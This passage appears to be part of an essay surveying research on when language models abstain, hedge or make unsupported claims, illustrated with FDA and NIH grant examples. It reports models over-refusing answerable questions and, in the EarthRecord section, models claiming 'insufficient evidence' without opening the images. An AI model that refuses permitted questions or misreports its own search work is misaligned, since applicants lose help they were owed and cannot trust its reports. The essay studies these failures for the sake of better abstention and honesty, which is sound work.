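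Often no page answers the question, and search agents handle that badly. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their rate of correctly abstaining on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. A search nearly always returns something, and the models tended to build an answer from it.

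Models abstained more often when the search results included a page that said the answer was unknown. Agencies rarely publish lists of what they don't expect, so a search about the clinicians is unlikely to find such a page.

### Refusing questions that a drug label can't answer

In FDARxBench, the drug-label test from earlier, leading models refused about 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also too many of the answerable ones. Xiong and colleagues combine both kinds of error in an F1 score, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.70. If it refused 99% of the unanswerable questions, that score implies that only about 54% of its refusals were correct. The smallest model, Llama 8B, had the best score, 0.80.

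These questions were also easier to spot than an ungrounded claim about FDA would be. Xiong and colleagues wrote them by inserting a medical term that appeared nowhere in the label, so a word search would have exposed every one. FDA's software guidance often mentions clinicians, so to catch an ungrounded claim that people who check extracted data must be licensed, a model would have to notice that none of those passages sets that requirement.

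### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is still the broadest test of abstention. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, while others contained a false premise, left out a necessary detail, concerned events after the model's training or depended on personal opinion. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

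Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with their original versions. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers. A prompt that described when to abstain helped models with and without the extra training.

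Models did comparatively well on questions with no known answer, but that result may not apply to the clinician claim. Such questions are often easy to recognize, like one in the test by Xie and colleagues about who won the 2030 World Cup. The question of who may check extracted data is harder to recognize as unanswerable because it sounds like something FDA must have settled.

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, and reasoning doesn't always make models worse at abstaining. In TRAPSBench, it made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more often on unanswerable cases and one Qwen model less often.

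Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested newer models on 194 questions from Arctic research. Each question had one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining became the only correct choice. The last column below follows from their published rates and is approximate:

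| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
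| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The increase may be small partly because a model that doesn't know the finding should abstain in both versions. No Arctic scientist checked the questions.

The table also shows that the more cautious model gave fewer right answers. When the right answer was among the options, Astra got about 34 questions in 100 right and 3 wrong, and declined the other 63. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol got about 58 right and 42 wrong. Astra is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. That is probably the case for a start-up, which might spend months on unnecessary work because of a wrong answer.

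The best 2026 models also range from very cautious to quite reckless on general factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark relaunched in October 2026, reports how often a model answers wrongly among the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered another 22% wrongly, which is about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

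### When the prompt causes the abstention

A model can say "I don't know" without a good basis. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for about a third of the questions, although every question had an answer. Adding the option to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

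Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

When the researchers removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues take this as proof that the models could answer. But the models would also score about this well if they knew roughly a third of the answers and guessed the rest, which means much of the uncertainty may have been real. Their explanations were less defensible, because when asked why they had abstained, they attributed it to the question at least 94% of the time and almost never to their own ability.

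Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar effect of wording in 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt told each model to answer only if it was at least 75% likely to be right, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, the threshold barely affected whether they answered. A developer who only counted abstentions would wrongly conclude that the added line had made these models careful.

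*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal numbers made four models abstain on 94% to 99% of questions that had answers.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, contains the clearest case of models wrongly reporting that they lack evidence. Three recent OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, chose "insufficient evidence" in 30% to 43% of their runs on questions about recognising features, although every question had an answer. In most of those runs, they hadn't opened an image. Claude Opus 5.5 consistently answered some of the same questions correctly, so the evidence was there. If the start-up's model reports that it found no FDA policy on checkers, the start-up should find out whether the model searched for one.

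### Rewarding models for holding back

Developers can train models directly to abstain. A common scheme gives a fixed penalty for wrong answers and no points for abstaining, much like the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that TruthRL, one such method, uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

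*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models of the time rarely abstained on maths problems, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 for wrong answers. It proposes building the penalty into training instead, with a separate model for each level. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

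The main danger of training a model to abstain is that it may learn to decline every question before it has found any right answers. Training usually compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score highest and are reinforced. Once the model always abstains, all its replies score the same and training has nothing to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap", and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about the same kind of collapse.

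*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents and tries to avoid the trap by setting the reward for abstaining separately for each question, based on an estimate of how often the agent got it right before training. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the agent earns 0.2 points for abstaining on a question it got right 80% of the time, and 0.9 points on one it got right 10% of the time. If the agent starts abstaining too often overall, the reward for abstaining falls.

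It is harder to train one model to adjust its caution to the situation. Moon trained a small model at two levels of required confidence and found that it didn't follow other levels consistently. A version trained at four levels answered less often as the required confidence rose, but still failed a test Moon had set in advance.

### Training models to report their own guesses

A developer could also let the model answer and train it to label its guesses. Moon cites Lin and others (2022) and Kapoor and others (2024), who used further training to teach models to state well-calibrated confidence. Like the abstention rewards above, this approach needs questions with known answers, so neither can use the question about the clinicians.

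A model's report about its sources is easier to check than its claim about what a regulator wants. If a search agent reports finding no FDA document on who may check extracted data, the developer can see in the log which pages it opened, and a system like the one by Abdaljalil and colleagues could search them for support. The developer can then mark the report as accurate or inaccurate without knowing what FDA wants. Training could reward the model for correctly labelling each claim as coming from a particular page, from memory or from its own reasoning.

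No one appears to have published a test of such training on claims about gatekeepers, and it would have limits. When a model makes a claim from memory, only the developer could search the training text for a basis, and might find only blogs. The reward would also have to penalise a model for overlooking a source that was there. Otherwise the model could learn to report that it has no source without looking, much as the models in *EarthRecord* reported insufficient evidence without opening an image.

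## What should a model say instead, and does it help?

A model should tell the applicant what each claim rests on, and support its advice on her draft with reasons she can check. Experiments using medical and general-knowledge questions with known answers suggest that people rely less on a model's answers when it simply says "I'm not sure", and in one study this also helped them get more questions right. The approach proposed here is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested whether applicants decide better when a model explains the basis for its claims about a regulator, journal or grant panel.

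### The grant answer, rewritten

The biologist from the first section asked whether to change anything in her four-aim draft. Suppose that her fourth aim needs a strain of mice that she will have only if the second aim succeeds. A model could then rewrite its answer like this:

| First answer | Rewritten answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Research Strategy section can run to 12 pages. | NIH's page-limit table allows 12 pages. Check your funding announcement, which can override it. | Published rule |
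| You'll get the critiques about 30 days after the panel meets. | NIAID, one of NIH's institutes, tells applicants to expect the critiques within about 30 days. | Published procedure |
| Reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims, | NIH lists overambitious plans among reviewers' common complaints. Published grant advice recommends two to four aims, mostly from experience, so four is normal. | Reported pattern |
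| so cut the fourth. | I'd still cut or shrink the fourth aim. It needs mice that you'll have only if the second aim works. | Inference from a general principle |
| | Some reviewers may prefer three aims, but that's a guess. | Guess |
| With three focused aims, NIH should fund this one. | NIH funded 13% of comparable applications in 2025. I can't tell whether your chances are better. | Published base rate |
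| | Before you cut anything, ask the programme officer whether the scope suits an R01. | Next step |

The model still recommends changing the fourth aim, but its reason is now the general principle that part of a plan may never happen if it depends on the uncertain result of another part. The biologist can argue with this reason, unlike the claim that "reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims". If a colleague already breeds the mice, for example, the objection disappears.

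A quick way to check this kind of advice is to delete the reviewer from the sentence. "Reviewers will hate this paragraph" can become "This paragraph is hard to follow, because it names three proteins before it explains what the experiment measures." The biologist can reread the paragraph and check whether that is true. Deleting the reviewers from the original advice about aims leaves only "cut the fourth", with no reason given.

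Some good advice depends on who will review the draft. A foundation may prefer applied research, for example, and a model can't learn that from the draft. It needs evidence about the foundation, such as a list of its past awards.

A model can also get the labels wrong, for example by crediting a tip to an NIH page that doesn't contain it. But the biologist can open a page that the model names, and a checking system like the ones in the last section could compare the claim with that page before she sees the claim.

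### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives a rule of thumb that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). The rule clearly applies to the claim about the fourth aim, since the biologist might drop part of her research because of it.

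One of OpenAI's worked examples is very similar to a claim about what a regulator, journal or grant panel wants. A user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation, which Acme has never explained. In the preferred answer, the model gives the reasons that reports suggest, adds others that "might" apply, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model states Acme's motives as fact. It also rejects an answer that says only that the motives are hard to know.

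The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because this ranking depends on truth, a confident invented claim about reviewers would rank highest if it happened to be right. The Acme example is a better guide to ungrounded claims.

The ranking also doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose a confident answer scores 2 points if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 1 or −1, and silence scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, a confident answer scores 4p − 2 on average and a hedged one 2p − 1. The model should then be confident above 50% and silent below it, and hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead, the model should hedge when p is between 50%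 and 80%.

The section on uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest of the five levels of authority described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so a company that builds a grant-writing tool on an OpenAI model can override it. In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update matters when an applicant's own question contains an unsupported claim, as in "Reviewers hate four aims, so which one should I cut?"

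*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. Two of its honesty requirements, quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*, are that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and should try to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". A model that has absorbed a tip from fifty blogs might be sincere, as Clifford's shipowner was when he believed his ship was safe, but it would still fail the requirement about evidence.

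Published measurements are too coarse to show whether models follow these norms. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking, which judged all the responses, including its own, scored highest at 89%. The test averages fewer than three prompts per point, too few to show much about unsupported claims in particular, and OpenAI has since released newer models. According to a set of notes also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence that includes honesty. Neither company appears to have published a rate for unsupported claims about third parties such as reviewers.

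### Do people act on "I'm not sure"?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight wrong. In two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…"). The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model:

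| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Searched the web themselves | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

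Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, participants did their own web search for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A search can answer a medical question, but the biologist who searches for reviewers' views on a fourth aim will mostly find more advice columns. Hedging could therefore help less with claims about what gatekeepers want.

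The group without AI was also slightly more accurate than the group that saw first-person hedges, so in this experiment the hedges mostly undid harm from the AI's wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions so that the AI was wrong on half of them. A more accurate system would probably have done less harm even without hedges.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they did so 4% of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the gap between "sure" and "confident" may be noise. But if a model writes "I'm not sure, maybe" about a claim with moderate support, many applicants will probably ignore the claim. Describing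 the support, as in "one former panel chair complained about this", gives them more information for judging it.

### Knowing that an answer is doubtful may not be enough

Hedges should be more useful if they match how likely the model is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* describes experiments with 301 people and three models that are now old. After people read the models' ordinary explanations, the readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

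The researchers then showed 179 of the participants explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. To simulate a model whose wording matches its confidence, they kept only the judgements for which the two happened to match. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments, those who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

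According to *U-Lens* (2026), cues help people notice uncertainty in long answers, but people still have to work out which doubts deserve attention and what to do next. An applicant who learns that a claim is doubtful may also not know what to do next, so the rewritten answer ends by suggesting someone to ask.

### Flags on single claims

The closest test of flags on parts of an answer gave discouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight medical questions and gave everyone the same AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single bar for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

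None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The percentages on each step made them less likely to search the web or check the links, apparently because they relied on the percentages instead. Flagging one sentence may also make the others look checked, although the study did not test that explanation.

These results count against the idea that more detailed flags make people more careful. They are weaker evidence about labels like those in the rewritten answer. With an average of 48 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate gain in accuracy. The groups' displays also differed in kind, not just in level of detail. And all of the displays showed how unsure the model was, whereas "I have no evidence on this" indicates that a source is missing.

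Labels based on sources are preferable to labels based on a model's own confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that flagged claims by its own confidence might therefore hedge about the page limit and state the reviewers' tastes as fact.

Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users. For grant advice, such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several hundred scientists the same four-aim draft, along with the claim that reviewers dislike a fourth aim. One group would read the claim as a flat statement, another with "I'm not sure, but" in front, and a third with "I have no evidence for this" and the name of someone to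 ask. The researchers would count how many people in each group cut the aim and how many asked someone about it. They wouldn't need to know what NIH reviewers think, because an invented claim gives nobody a good reason to cut the aim.

### Can advice survive all these caveats?

Chatbots already carry general warnings that they make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers anyway, but they also cite work by Metzger and others in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. General warnings may therefore do some good, but because the same warning appears under every answer, the biologist can't learn from it that the page limit is reliable and the claim about reviewers isn't.

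Heavy hedging can also put users off. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it used first-person hedges, and one participant called it "very non-committal". According to OpenAI's release notes, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut unnecessary caveats, along with overly declarative phrasing, in response to user feedback. Anthropic's constitution treats the risk of Claude being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" as just as real as the risk of harm or dishonesty.

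These are good arguments against hedging everything. The rewritten answer expresses doubt in only two places, about what some reviewers may prefer and about the biologist's chances. But it is more than twice as long as the original, and in the experiments with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. The labels should therefore be short, and a model can leave them out when little depends on the claim. For example, if it guesses that reviewers prefer one font to another, the biologist loses nothing by switching.

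In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which interprets users' own accounts, a quarter of participants described checking answers according to how serious a mistake would be for them. Others didn't check because they assumed the model was reliable. A model could help these users by pointing out which claim would have serious consequences if it were wrong.

A model can still give applicants the judgement they came for and tell them what to do, as a human adviser would, without falsely assuring them that somebody knows how the panel will react. "I'd cut the fourth aim" is a firm recommendation, and the reason about the mice supports it. OpenAI's Spec similarly says that when a user asks for an opinion, the model should present it as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. The model can also include common tips, as long as it describes them as tips.

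### Asking the gatekeeper

The best next step is often to ask the regulator, journal or funder directly. At NIH, programme officers manage grants in a particular field but don't score the applications. They can tell the biologist whether her project fits the institute's interests and whether the scope looks right. Their opinion of what a panel will think is still second-hand, even if they have listened to many panels. She will probably get a more useful reply if she asks "Is this too much work for five years?" rather than "What do reviewers like?"

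Asking a regulator can be riskier if Shrestha is right that a question can turn a soft preference into a requirement. The FDA lets companies leave its objections unresolved if they explain why, but a reviewer may find it harder to drop an objection after putting it in writing.

How much this matters depends on how far asking hardens FDA's position. Take the company whose data checkers weren't licensed clinicians, with the same invented delays as before: five months to redo the validation now, or eight if FDA insists on it in the middle of a review. Suppose that asking takes one month, and call the chance that FDA would insist q. The average delays, in months, are:

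- 5 for redoing the work at once
- 8q for submitting as is
- 1 + 5q for asking first, if asking doesn't change FDA's position

Asking is then the quickest choice when q is between about 33% and 80%. If the question makes FDA 10 percentage points more likely to insist, that range shrinks to 50% to 70%. If it adds 20 points, asking is never the quickest choice. So the consultants' warning could be right, but nobody has published the figures needed to check it. A model should present the warning as one consultant's opinion, alongside FDA's view that early feedback may shorten reviews.

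It also helps to ask early. If a company asks who may check its data before it hires anyone to do so, it can follow even a strict answer without redoing any work.
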